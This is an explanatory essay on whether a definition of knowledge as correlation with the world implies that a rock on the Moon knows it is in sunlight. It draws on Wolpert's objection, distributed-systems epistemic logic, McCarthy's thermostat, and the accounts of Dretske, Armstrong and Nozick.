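# Can a Rock Know It Is in Sunlight? Knowledge Defined by Correlation with the World

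## The rock on the Moon and the definition of knowledge it tests

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. It took its modern form in the 1950s. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows a fact if it holds in every possible world consistent with the person's information, and most later work builds on this idea. Economists and computer scientists have since adopted it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) recounts. Many of them take an agent to know whatever is true in every world that is indistinguishable from the actual one given the agent's information.

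This definition refers to information but not to a mind. A rock on the Moon heats up in sunlight and cools in the dark, so its temperature carries information about the light. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute pointed out that, with a suitable choice of what counts as the rock's information, the definition implies that the rock knows whether it is in sunlight. He called this a pathology, but gave it only a few lines in the introduction to a long paper about what observers can learn of the universe that contains them, and did not work the example out. It is worth working out because whether the rock counts as knowing depends on choices that those few lines leave open.

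### World-states, events and the knowledge operator

Wolpert had in mind the version of the definition that is common in game theory and mathematical economics. Its models are named after the game theorist Robert Aumann.

A world-state is one complete way the universe could be. For Wolpert it is an entire history of the universe, so a claim about the rock needs a time, as in "the rock is in sunlight at time t". U is the set of world-states under consideration, and u is any one of them. An event is a set of world-states. In Wolpert's example, the event that London has no clouds on 1 January 2000 is the set of all histories in which London has no clouds that day. Because events are sets, "E and F" is the overlap of E and F, "not-E" is everything in U outside E, and E implies F when E lies wholly inside F.

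A partition divides U into groups that do not overlap and that together cover all of U. Two world-states share a group when the system's own state does not tell them apart. Write P(u) for the group that contains u. The knowledge operator K then takes an event E and returns the world-states in which the system counts as knowing E:

K(E) = { u : P(u) ⊆ E }

The system knows E at u if E holds everywhere in the group containing u. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), gives the rule in this form. (Wolpert writes K(u) for the group itself.) A system knows *whether* E holds if it knows E or knows not-E, which is the case at every world-state in K(E) or K(not-E).

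Since every world-state belongs to its own group, no system knows anything false. Wolpert also reaches this result by starting from belief. A belief operator assigns a group to each world-state, and it is a knowledge operator if the assigned group always contains the actual world-state. "Belief" here is only a name for the assignment and doesn't imply an opinion or attitude, so a rock can have one just as a person can.

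The rule gives sensible answers when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zoe, who can hear the yard but not see it. A hen in the yard would cluck all the time, and a dog would never bark. Of the four possible combinations of hen and dog, Zoe can distinguish only those with a hen from those without. So when there is a hen and no dog, she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. But the model would be the same if Zoe were replaced by a microphone on the windowsill, with one electrical state for clucking and another for silence, because the partition records only which differences in the world affect the system.

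### The rock in a small model

The Moon is a good setting because it has no atmosphere to carry heat from lit ground to dark. According to NASA's *Temperature Variation on the Moon* (2024), the surface near the equator reaches about 120 °C by day and drops to about −130 °C at night, and daylight and darkness each last about 14 Earth days. UCLA's figures (2018) for Diviner, which maps the Moon's temperatures from orbit, give a lower minimum of about 95 kelvin (−178 °C), just before sunrise.

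We consider a fixed time t and four world-states. State *a* is the only one in which a meteoroid strikes the far side of the Moon at t.

| World-state | Light on the rock at t | Rock's temperature at t |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | sunlit | hot |
| *b* | sunlit | hot |
| *c* | shaded | cold |
| *d* (just after sunset) | shaded | still hot |

If we leave out *d* for now, the rock's temperature partitions the world-states into a hot group, {a, b}, and a cold group, {c}. The event "sunlit" is {a, b}, which contains the whole group of both *a* and *b*, so K(sunlit) = {a, b}. By the same reasoning, K(shaded) = {c}. Together these cover all of U, so the rock knows in every state whether it is in sunlight. At *a*, a meteoroid has struck the far side, but the rock does not know this because its group also contains *b*, where none has struck.

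Adding *d* enlarges the hot group to {a, b, d}, which no longer fits inside "sunlit", so K(sunlit) becomes empty. "Shaded" is now {c, d}, and only *c* has its whole group inside that event, so K(shaded) is still {c}. The cold rock still knows that it is in shade, but the hot rock in full sunlight no longer knows anything about the light, even though the rock at *a* and *b* is unchanged.

World-state *d* does occur on the Moon. Lunar rocks take longer than the soil to heat up and cool down, as NASA notes, and large rocks stay warmer through the long night. Hayne, Bandfield and colleagues (2017), in *Global regolith thermophysical properties of the Moon*, estimate that the monthly cycle of heating and cooling penetrates only about 4 to 10 centimetres into typical soil but up to about a metre into solid rock, so a boulder holds heat to a much greater depth when night falls. Mornings cause a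 similar problem. If we add a fifth world-state in which the Sun has just risen on a rock that is still cold, K(shaded) is empty too.

Adding world-states to the model can only remove knowledge, as long as the rule for sorting them stays the same, because it can only make the groups larger. Some of the knowledge it removes is suspect anyway. In the model with *a*, *b* and *c*, the cold rock counts as knowing that no meteoroid has struck the far side, but only because the model contains no history that combines shade with a strike. A careful modeler would include one, and the rock would then no longer count as knowing this.

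A finer partition can let the rock know more. If the histories are grouped by the rock's exact temperature, the rock at its noon maximum shares a group only with sunlit histories, and at its minimum before dawn only with dark ones. In between, the rock passes through the same temperatures as it warms in the morning light and cools in the dark after sunset, so it knows neither that it is sunlit nor that it is dark. If the histories are grouped by temperature at every depth, even *d* may separate from *a* and *b*, because a rock that has just lost the Sun cools from the outside in. But U might also include histories in which an astronaut warms the rock with a heater at midnight, carefully enough to copy the noon pattern, and then K(sunlit) is empty again.

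So whether the rock knows depends on which world-states the model admits and on which features of the rock define the groups. Wolpert allows for the second choice when he says that one gets the result by defining the rock's operator "appropriately". The same dependence applies to people. Fagin and colleagues describe someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day who knows that it is sunny there. They assume that he does not consider it possible that he is hallucinating in the rain. If the model admits a hallucinating walker whose experience is exactly the same, the person no longer knows that it is sunny, just as the rock no longer did. A defender of the definition who admits odd histories to deny that the rock knows will have to explain why odd histories about people should be excluded.

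### What else the rock would know

If the rock knows that it is in sunlight, as it does in the model without *d*, then by the definition it also knows everything that follows from that fact. If E lies inside F, any group inside E is also inside F, so a system that knows E knows F. More generally, a system knows everything that follows from what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. Wolpert illustrates it with someone who multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the product. The product has only one factorisation into primes, so by the definition the agent immediately knows the two primes, even without a computer to find them. The rock also knows every theorem of arithmetic, whether it is hot or cold, because each theorem holds in every world-state. The corresponding event is therefore the whole of U, and every group lies inside U.

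Textbook writers are aware of this and explain which reading of "knows" would make it acceptable. Fagin and colleagues allow that the properties may be reasonable if "the agent knows" means that something follows from the agent's information. They discuss a puzzle in which children must work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy, and remark that a child who is not very bright might have enough information to answer but still be unable to. The chapter *Epistemic Logic* in *Logic 2: Modal Logic* uses the term "implicit knowledge" for whatever follows from a person's information, whether or not the person realises it.

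Wolpert raises the problems of logical omniscience and the rock together, but they are separate. He mentions several attempts to solve the first, such as limiting the agent's computing power or using models that include logically impossible worlds, and judges that none has proved broadly convincing. Even a successful solution would not solve the second problem, because under the definition the rock would still know it was in sunlight, even if it drew no conclusions from that fact.

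The definition also has consequences for self-knowledge, because K(E), the event that the system knows E, is itself an event to which K can be applied. K(E) consists of all the whole groups that lie inside E. Applying K to a set of whole groups returns the same set, so K(K(E)) = K(E), which means that a system that knows E knows that it knows E. Logicians call this positive introspection. The world-states outside K(E) also form whole groups, because removing whole groups from a partition leaves only whole groups. Therefore K(not-K(E)) = not-K(E), which means that a system that does not know E knows that it does not, a property called negative introspection.

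The full model with *d* illustrates both. K(shaded) is {c}, and K({c}) is also {c}, so the cold rock knows that it knows it is in shade. At *a*, *b* and *d*, the rock does not know that it is in shade. These three world-states make up the hot group, so the hot rock knows that it does not know it is in shade.

Wolpert's paper makes a mistake about negative introspection. Near the end, he writes that the rule "cannot hold for the event-based framework" because the event "Alice does not know E" cannot contain any world-state that belongs to its own group. But every world-state in a partition belongs to its own group, so if Wolpert's reason were right, the event would always be empty and Alice would know everything. Fagin and colleagues prove that negative introspection holds in every model whose indistinguishability relation is an equivalence relation, which amounts to a partition. Zoe, for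 example, knows that she does not know there is a dog in the yard. The mistake does not affect the argument about the rock. If anything, it led Wolpert to understate his case, because the definition also implies that whenever the rock does not know something, it knows that it does not know it.

People do not always know whether they know something. The chapter *Epistemic Logic* describes someone with misleading evidence against a true claim. This person does not know that the claim is false, since it isn't, but may well believe that they know it, and so does not know that they don't. Positive introspection is also disputed. Some philosophers hold that a person knows a fact only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A person might only just meet that standard, so that in some very similar situation they would not have known the fact. In that case they know it without knowing that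 they know it.

*Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) starts from weaker rules, with only two conditions on K. Truth requires K(E) to lie inside E, and Monotonicity requires that whoever knows E also knows whatever E implies. Positive introspection, negative introspection and K(U) = U are further assumptions. Without K(U) = U, the agent can have a limited capacity to process the information in the model. The operator can also return the empty set for every event, which would suit a rock. But the temperature-based operator also satisfies both conditions, and they give no reason to assign one operator to rocks and the other to people.

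### The objection in premises

Wolpert's few lines amount to an argument:

1. The rock's temperature tracks sunlight: it settles whether the rock is in sunlight.
2. By the definition, a system whose state tracks a fact in this way knows whether the fact holds.
3. The rock knows nothing.
4. So the definition is wrong.

The argument is valid if the conclusion means that tracking is not enough for knowledge. Tracking might still be necessary, and the example is no evidence either way.

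Premise 1 is false for an actual boulder if we divide its states simply into hot and cold, as the warm rock at dusk shows. This is a weak defence of the definition, because the objector can choose a state of the rock that tracks sunlight more closely. For example, sunlight dislodges electrons and sets atoms vibrating in the rock's outermost layer almost at once. Nearly any object has some physical feature that tracks some fact about its surroundings over a reasonable range of histories, and the argument needs only one such case.

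One might reply to premise 2 that the textbooks define knowledge for agents, and a rock is not an agent. This accurately describes how people use the models, but it concedes most of the objector's point. The formal definition contains a set of world-states and a partition, with no test for which things may have a partition. If the restriction to agents is what excludes rocks, then part of what makes something a knower is missing from the definition and still needs to be stated.

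Premise 3 rests on ordinary judgement. Wolpert does not argue for it, and few people would expect him to. But it is the premise that someone who accepts the definition will deny, and the denial is not obviously absurd, because people use "knows" loosely in ordinary speech.

One response is to accept that the rock knows, in the only sense the theory was meant to capture. Computer scientists who ascribe knowledge to machines from outside can defend themselves along these lines. Other responses keep the tracking requirement and add a condition to it. One could require the knower to believe what it knows. Wolpert requires that it be able to answer questions correctly about what it knows, and he builds this requirement into a formal model called the inference device. One could instead require that the state which tracks the fact also guide what the system does. Or one could require consciousness,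 as Wolpert suggests when he says that the definition leaves out the fact that knowers are sentient. These conditions would count different systems as knowers. For example, a thermostat uses its information about temperature whenever it switches on a boiler, but hardly anyone thinks that it is conscious.

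## Knowledge ascribed from outside the system

In the 1980s computer scientists had a practical reason to say that machines know things. No machine in a network has information about the whole network, so each has to act on the information that has reached it. Engineers would explain that one machine could not stop yet because it did not know whether another had received a value. Several researchers turned this way of speaking into a definition of knowledge, which the rock on the Moon satisfies. They used the definition even though they were aware that it leaves out the ability to answer questions.

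### Local states and global states

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi gave the definition in *What Can Machines Know?* in 1986, for any system of components in an environment. At any moment each component is in some local state, such as the contents of its memory. The global state consists of all the local states and the state of the environment. A component knows a fact in a global state s if the fact holds in every global state of the system where the component has the same local state as in s.

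This is the same knowledge operator, with global states in place of world-states. The rock's temperature is its local state, and the light is part of its environment.

Deciding which states to admit is different for a designed network than for a natural object like the Moon. A system here is a set of runs, and a run is one complete way the system could behave over time. The designers of a network know its programs and which messages might get lost, so they can decide in a principled way which runs are possible. The Moon has no such program, which is partly why it was hard to say whether the model should include an astronaut with a heater.

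Fagin and colleagues called this notion of knowledge "external" in their 1986 paper. They wrote that a process "cannot answer questions based on its knowledge" in this sense, and they meant the notion for a designer who reasons about the system. In 2017, Wolpert made the ability to answer questions the defining feature of a knower. Fagin and colleagues had already conceded that a process cannot do this with external knowledge, but they did not regard that as a defect because, in their account, the designer answers the questions.

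In *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern applies the definition broadly, remarking that the components of a system could be agents in a bargaining session, robots, or even the wires in a digital circuit. If a wire can know something under this definition, there is little reason to deny that a rock can. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, point out that a processor can have such knowledge without being aware of it and without computing anything.

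How much a component knows also depends on how much of it the observer may inspect. Katz and Taubenfeld, in *What Processes Know*, illustrate this with a program of two processes. The first picks 1 or 2 and sends it to the second. The second, which has already picked a number y from 1, 2 and 3, sends back the sum. The first process then replaces its own number with the sum. Suppose it picked 1 and the sum is 3.

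| What the observer may use | What the first process knows about y |
|---|---|
| The program text only | y is 1, 2, 3 or not yet set |
| Also the point the process has reached | y is 1, 2 or 3 |
| Also its current memory, which holds the 3 | y is 1 or 2 |
| Also its full history, including the 1 it picked | y is 2 |

All four lines describe the same process at the same moment. In the third line, the process has overwritten its own number, so an observer can work out only that the two numbers add up to 3. Katz and Taubenfeld ask what it means for "(an observer of) a process" to know something. The words in brackets are accurate because, on their definition, a process knows whatever someone could prove from the permitted information.

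### Building a circuit that tracks a condition

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Pack Kaelbling used the same definition to build machines. *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes the usual view in artificial intelligence at the time, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. A robot built this way has to keep updating its sentences and drawing inferences from them while the world changes. Rosenschein thought this often required too much computation for a machine that must react quickly and continuously.

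Rosenschein and Kaelbling defined a machine's knowledge by the relation between its state and its environment instead of by the sentences it stores, an approach they called situated automata. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), they showed that knowledge defined as correlation obeys the standard logical rules even if the machine stores no formulas. They applied the definition to the smallest parts of a circuit, its gates and delays, and treated each as an agent.

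A later report, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, includes a method for designing a circuit so that its states carry chosen information. The designer first decides what each input value u and each internal value v should mean, and a meaning here is a condition in the world. Write M_in(u) and M(v) for these conditions. The designer also describes how the world changes: S takes a condition that holds now and returns what must then hold one tick of the clock later. Finally, R takes a condition and returns the internal value that captures as much of it as the circuit can represent. The rule for updating the circuit is then

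next value = R( S( M_in(u) ∩ M(v) ) )

The circuit stores the value that stands for what must be true at the next tick, given what the input and the old internal value together mean. It starts with the value that R gives for the initial condition of the world.

A short proof by induction shows that the circuit's internal value is always correct if its inputs are reliable and the designer's description of the world is true. The initial value is correct by construction. If the internal value is correct at one tick, both conditions in the formula hold at that tick, so S returns a condition that is true at the next tick. R then returns a value whose meaning follows from that condition, so the new value is also correct.

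Rosenschein's example is a circuit that tracks the age of someone called Fred. One location in it holds a bit and a number. The pair (1, 14) means that Fred is at least 14, and a pair that starts with 0 means nothing. Given two pairs that both start with 1, the circuit keeps the larger number. Suppose the designer adds the fact that 18-year-olds can vote. The compiler, the program that turns the description into a circuit, then adds a comparison that outputs 1 only if the bit is 1 and the number is at least 18. The finished circuit can therefore carry the information that Fred can vote, although it contains no sentence about voting and makes no inference about it, because the compiler did all the reasoning before the circuit ran. Rosenschein's team built a prototype compiler, RULER, and tried it on a few small problems such as tracking objects.

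A circuit like this is a more convincing example of the definition than a rock is, because the designer chose what its states should mean and arranged the wiring to fit, and other parts of the machine use the information to choose actions. But the definition does not require a designer, an intended meaning or any action, so it applies to the rock's temperature too.

### Two generals and a messenger

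The definition has also led to theorems, and some of the best known concern messages that may not arrive. In an example from the 1986 paper, Alice sends Bob "Hello" over a line that may or may not be working. If the message arrives, Bob knows that the line works, but Alice does not, because her state is the same whether or not the message arrived.

The coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from earlier work by Jim Gray, extends this to two generals camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and might get lost or captured, though on this night he gets through every time.

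General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that the acknowledgement arrived. A would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message that arrives adds one level of "he knows that I know", but the general who sent the last message is always unsure whether it got through.

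So no fixed number of messages is enough. If no messages are delivered, B never hears of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now assume that no plan works with k delivered messages, and suppose that one works with k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since neither general may ever attack alone, the other must attack even if the last message did not arrive. The plan would then work with only k delivered messages, which contradicts the assumption.

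Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They first prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, it is common knowledge that both are attacking. If A attacks, he also attacks in every situation he cannot tell apart from this one, because he follows fixed rules. The plan is correct, so B attacks in all those situations too. By the definition of knowledge, A therefore knows that both are attacking, and the same reasoning applies to B. So in every situation where both attack, both know that they are both attacking. Since each knows he is in such a situation, each also knows that they both know it, and repeating this step gives every further level of common knowledge.

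Their second theorem says that if messages can always fail to arrive, a group can have common knowledge of a fact only if it would also have had it with no messages delivered. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five, even without messages. But the generals cannot have common knowledge that they are attacking, because without messages nobody attacks, so under any correct plan they never attack.

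The generals don't need minds for the proof to work. It applies equally to two machines, and computer scientists care about the problem because machines have to agree on things over unreliable connections. Halpern and Moses often credit a processor with knowing everything that follows from its complete history, however hard that would be to work out. Wolpert calls this feature a pathology, but it helps the proof because, as Halpern and Moses note, a processor that cannot coordinate with that much knowledge cannot coordinate at all. If the definition required the generals to work out and believe whatever they knew, the proof would leave open whether cleverer generals could succeed.

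### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a simple thermostat has three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK, but no opinions about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

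McCarthy held that such an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful if it helps people understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he saw a modest benefit in having the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms.

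His most convincing example is a repair. The upper floor of his house was too hot, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, so neither thermostat was mistaken. Beliefs like these can be false, unlike anything a system knows under the knowledge operator. If a thermostat's thermometer might stick, then under the operator the thermostat knows less, which is of little help to a plumber trying to find the faulty part.

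The rock fails McCarthy's test of usefulness. He prefers the ascription that accounts for a system's behaviour and internal changes with the fewest beliefs, and he expects this to rule out beliefs for stones "that don't change and don't behave". The rock on the Moon does change, so that remark does not settle the matter. We could ascribe two beliefs to it, "it is light" when it is hot and "it is dark" when it is cold, but they would predict nothing that its temperature does not already predict. The rock also has no goal that its warming would serve. Nor would the beliefs help with repair, because a rock that is still warm after sunset is not faulty, whereas a thermostat that registers "too hot" in a freezing room is.

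The rock fails McCarthy's test less clearly than it first appears to. McCarthy considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since this might help someone repair it. Physically, the disconnected thermostat is much like the rock: its state varies with the temperature around it, and nothing further happens. But people have a use for thermostats. If a scientist began to use a boulder as a crude light meter, she might find it useful to say that the boulder "knows" when the Sun is up. McCarthy suggests that a program for planning trips might have to credit books with "a passive form of knowledge". His test therefore depends on whether it is useful to talk as if a thing knows something, and that can change while the thing itself stays the same.

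### Correlation in recent physics

Some physicists have reached a similar notion through quantum mechanics. In *Tractatus Quanticus*, Covoni and Rovelli (2025) present a picture of the world based on relational quantum mechanics, in which physical quantities have values only relative to other systems. They call *a* a fact relative to *b* if learning *b* would settle that *a* is the case. Any physical object can embody a perspective in this sense, and minds have no special part in it. They hold that the physical basis of knowledge is relative information between two systems, the subject and the object, and that gaining knowledge involves only ordinary physical interaction.

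Mutual information measures the link between two systems as the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the state of the other. Suppose the rock is lit half the time, and is always hot when lit and cold when dark. Its temperature then removes all uncertainty about the light, and the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose the rock is hot and lit 50% of the time, cold and dark 40% of the time, and hot and dark 10% of the time, just after sunset. The mutual information falls to about 0.42. When the rock is hot, the probability of sunlight is now only 5/6, so sunlight is no longer a fact relative to the hot rock. The knowledge operator gives the same result, but mutual information also shows that most of the connection remains.

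In the first case, Covoni and Rovelli's view implies that sunlight is a fact relative to the hot rock, but they do not say that the rock knows it. Their second main proposition describes a person's knowledge as "a particular kind of perspective", and a footnote ties the word "knowledge" to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which knowing belongs to human practices. So they claim that knowledge physically consists of correlation, but not that all correlation is knowledge.

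*The New Tractatus Program* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a commentary published in July, distinguishes three kinds of perspective. A physical perspective consists of interaction and correlation, an epistemic one consists of information available to a knower or system, and a conscious one also requires such things as memory and control. Every conscious perspective is physical, but not every physical perspective is conscious, so correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a conscious point of view. A detector, for example, may have only a physical perspective. The account of epistemic perspectives is less helpful in deciding whether a rock can know it is in sunlight. If the information must be available to a knower, one must already know what a knower is. If it can be available to any system, it remains unclear whether sunlight is available to a rock whose temperature depends on it.

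### What the technical sense protects

The external sense of "know" weakens Wolpert's argument, which needs two premises to be true in the same sense, that tracking amounts to knowledge and that the rock knows nothing. In the technical sense, the first is true but the second is false. In the everyday sense, the rock knows nothing, but a computer scientist can give up the premise about tracking. The argument therefore doesn't refute anyone who uses the definition only as a technical tool, which is how Halpern defends it. He grants that philosophers have made legitimate criticisms, but replies that the notion is useful and matches one way that system designers talk.

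Drawing everyday conclusions from the technical word "knows" can cause trouble. Engineers often say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its data has arrived and can safely delete its copy. That conclusion is sound because the sender's program can easily check whether the acknowledgement has come. But under the same definition, an eavesdropper who intercepts a message encrypted with a public key knows what the message says, as with Wolpert's two primes. A designer who took this at face value would conclude that public-key encryption hides nothing. Halpern and Moses accept that where knowledge has to match what processors can do, the definition often has to take their computing power into account. Later work on algorithmic knowledge does this by giving the agent a procedure for finding the answer.

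The generous definition is most useful in proofs that something cannot be done, but it needs to be supplemented to show what a system can do. Saying that the rock knows it is in sunlight doesn't imply that the rock can do anything, only that someone could use its temperature to find out about the light.

Not everyone who uses the definition can appeal to the designer, either. Wolpert took his version from game theory, where players are supposed to choose their own moves based on what they know. If a player's knowledge were only something an economist could infer from the player's state, it would be unclear why the player should act on it. Replying that "know" is a technical term does not address this problem.

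The definition also leaves the designer's own knowledge unexplained. The designer proves theorems about the network, works out what a component's state implies and answers questions about it. An observer can ascribe knowledge to her from outside too, based on the state of her brain, but that would credit her with every consequence of her information, including theorems she has not managed to prove. The definition does not capture the difference between those theorems and the ones she has proved.

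## Carrying information and having a belief

Philosophers had accounts of knowledge that exclude the rock long before Wolpert described it. Traditional accounts require a true belief and something more, usually a justification. From the 1960s onwards, several philosophers replaced the justification with a connection between the belief and the world that is much like tracking, but they still required a belief. On their accounts, the rock does not know that it is in sunlight, because it believes nothing. The rock meets their other requirements surprisingly well, so this answer depends on a good explanation of what a belief is.

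We can use a small, bare rock near the Moon's equator at local noon, when the Sun has been heating it for about seven Earth days, and call it hot if it is near its highest temperature. Choosing noon avoids the less clear cases around sunrise and sunset.

### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske began with the information that a signal carries, which he took to exist whether or not anyone can use it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

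P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities, and we can leave it out for a rock. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal that made each of two facts 0.91 probable would carry the information that each holds, but it might not carry the information that both hold, because the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Second, with the same threshold, information could be lost in copying. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, so the information would be missing at the end of a chain even though every link had passed it on. Third, someone who draws a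 ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, but a threshold of 0.94 would imply that they have the information that it is.

Dretske argued that information can require a probability of 1, even though springs break and people hallucinate, because we always measure it against a background that we treat as fixed. He called this background the channel conditions. An engineer reading a voltmeter, for example, ignores the possibility that its spring has lost its stiffness. Dretske admitted that what we hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. A modeler makes the same choice when deciding which world-states to admit. If the channel conditions rule out astronauts with heaters, the hot rock at noon carries the information that it is in sunlight.

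The definition is stricter than the knowledge operator in two ways. First, it excludes anything that already had a probability of 1 before the signal arrived, so the rock does not carry the information that 7 is prime. Second, it requires the connection to rest on a law of nature, so a thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be at the same temperature. For the same reason, the cold rock in the small model carries no information about meteoroids, even though it counted as knowing that no meteoroid had struck the far side of the Moon.

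To explain how information becomes belief, Dretske distinguished analog from digital coding. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple in analog form, mixed with information about its colour, its size and the bowl around it. The statement "that is an apple" carries the same information in digital form, without the rest. Someone who glances around a room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28, even though the experience contains that information. For Dretske, nothing cognitive happens until a system discards the excess and responds in the same way to inputs that share a piece of information but differ in other ways.

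The rock's temperature is analog. It depends on the light, but also on the height of the Sun, the colour of the rock and the dust on its surface, and nothing in the rock separates these influences. But belief requires more than coding information in digital form. Suppose a pebble on Earth is frozen to a ledge and drops when the morning sun melts the ice. Its fall is digital, because it depends on the thaw and not on whether the morning is mild or hot, yet nobody would say that the pebble believes it is warm.

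Dretske defined knowledge as a belief caused or sustained by information. The belief must come from the feature of the signal that carries the information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. But if any knock would have made you believe it, and other people might knock, then you don't know it, even if your friend is at the door. The rock lacks a belief but meets the causal part of the definition, because the energy of the sunlight both carries the information that the Sun is shining on the rock and heats it.

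### Armstrong's thermometer and Nozick's four conditions

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong came to a similar view through an old puzzle about reasons. If knowing something always requires a reason, and one must know the reason too, the chain of reasons never ends. In *Non-Inferential Knowledge (1)* (1973), a chapter of his book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, he concluded that there must be knowledge that does not rest on inference, and he compared it to the reading of a good thermometer. The laws of nature ensure that a good thermometer reads 20 °C only when the temperature is 20 °C, and no reasoning is involved. A true belief that is not knowledge is like the reading of a broken thermometer that shows the right temperature by luck.

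The following chapter, *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (1973), states the connection more exactly. The believer must have some property H such that whenever anyone with H believes something, it is true. H might be having normal eyesight and standing in good light. H must not be so specific that the situation could never recur, because then any lucky guess would count as knowledge. The rock has a suitable property too, since any small, bare rock that is hot at lunar noon is in sunlight.

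Armstrong also considered a simpler view, that one knows a fact if the fact causes the belief. Passages reproduced on the web page *David M. Armstrong* (2012) include his objection, which concerns a man so deranged that almost any strong stimulus makes him believe he hears a certain sound. On one occasion the stimulus happens to be that very sound. The fact causes his belief, but he doesn't know it, because his belief is not reliable. (Others have doubted that reliability is enough, as in the case of Truetemp, an imaginary man with a thermometer implanted in his head.)

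In Armstrong's thermometer comparison, the reading represents the belief. He was describing what turns a belief into knowledge, not claiming that thermometers know the temperature. The comparison therefore can't explain why a person has beliefs and a thermometer has none.

Robert Nozick put the connection in terms of what would have happened otherwise. According to Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter of his 1981 book, a person S knows that p if and only if:

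1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

When conditions 3 and 4 hold, the belief "tracks the truth". Condition 4 requires more than that p is true and S believes it, because it also covers other situations close to the actual one. Nozick imagined someone floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. If he were not in it, he wouldn't have the belief, so condition 3 holds. But the operators could easily have given him some other belief while he floated there, so condition 4 fails and he doesn't know that he is in a tank.

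We can apply conditions 3 and 4 to the rock by replacing "S believes that p" with "the rock is hot" and letting p be "the rock is in sunlight". If the rock were not in sunlight at noon, it would most likely have been in a boulder's shadow all morning, so it would be cold. If it were in sunlight, it would be hot, even if the dust around it lay slightly differently. Conditions 1, 3 and 4 hold, and only condition 2 fails.

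Nozick's version also gives a principled answer to the case of the astronaut with the heater. Only situations close to the actual one count, and on an empty Moon, a situation in which someone heats the rock at midnight is not close. It would be close if the rock lay beside a base whose crew warmed rocks at random. Nozick discussed a similar case, in which Henry sees a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies. Henry doesn't know that it is a barn, because if it weren't one, it might well be a copy, and he would still believe it was a barn. He may know if the copies are all in another country.

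The rock is also not logically omniscient by this test. If it is in sunlight, then nobody is using a heater in the dark to imitate the noon sun. But the rock would be just as hot if somebody were, so its heat tracks whether it is in sunlight without tracking whether somebody is heating it in the dark.

### Correlation as a matter of degree

Dretske's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but he started from the mathematical theory of communication, in which mutual information comes in degrees. When sun and shade are equally likely, an indicator that is always right carries 1 bit, the same amount as the earlier figure of ln 2. Now suppose that the indicator errs a tenth of the time, both in sun and in shade. The uncertainty that remains after a reading is

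0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the indicator carries about 0.53 bits. The rock that sometimes stayed hot after sunset was also wrong a tenth of the time, but it carried about 0.61 bits, because all its errors fell on one side and a cold reading still settled the matter. If a second indicator copies the first and makes errors at the same rate, it disagrees with the light 18% of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits.

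Under Dretske's definition, an indicator that gives both false positives and false negatives never carries the information that the rock is in sunlight, because even its best reading makes this only 0.9 probable. He added that a measure of how much information a channel carries is an average over many signals and does not identify the information in any particular one.

The ideal rock, whose state always matches the light, carries the full bit about whether it is in sunlight, and no person could carry more. So more correlation can't supply whatever the rock lacks, although a scale of degrees might suggest that knowledge is simply a lot of correlation.

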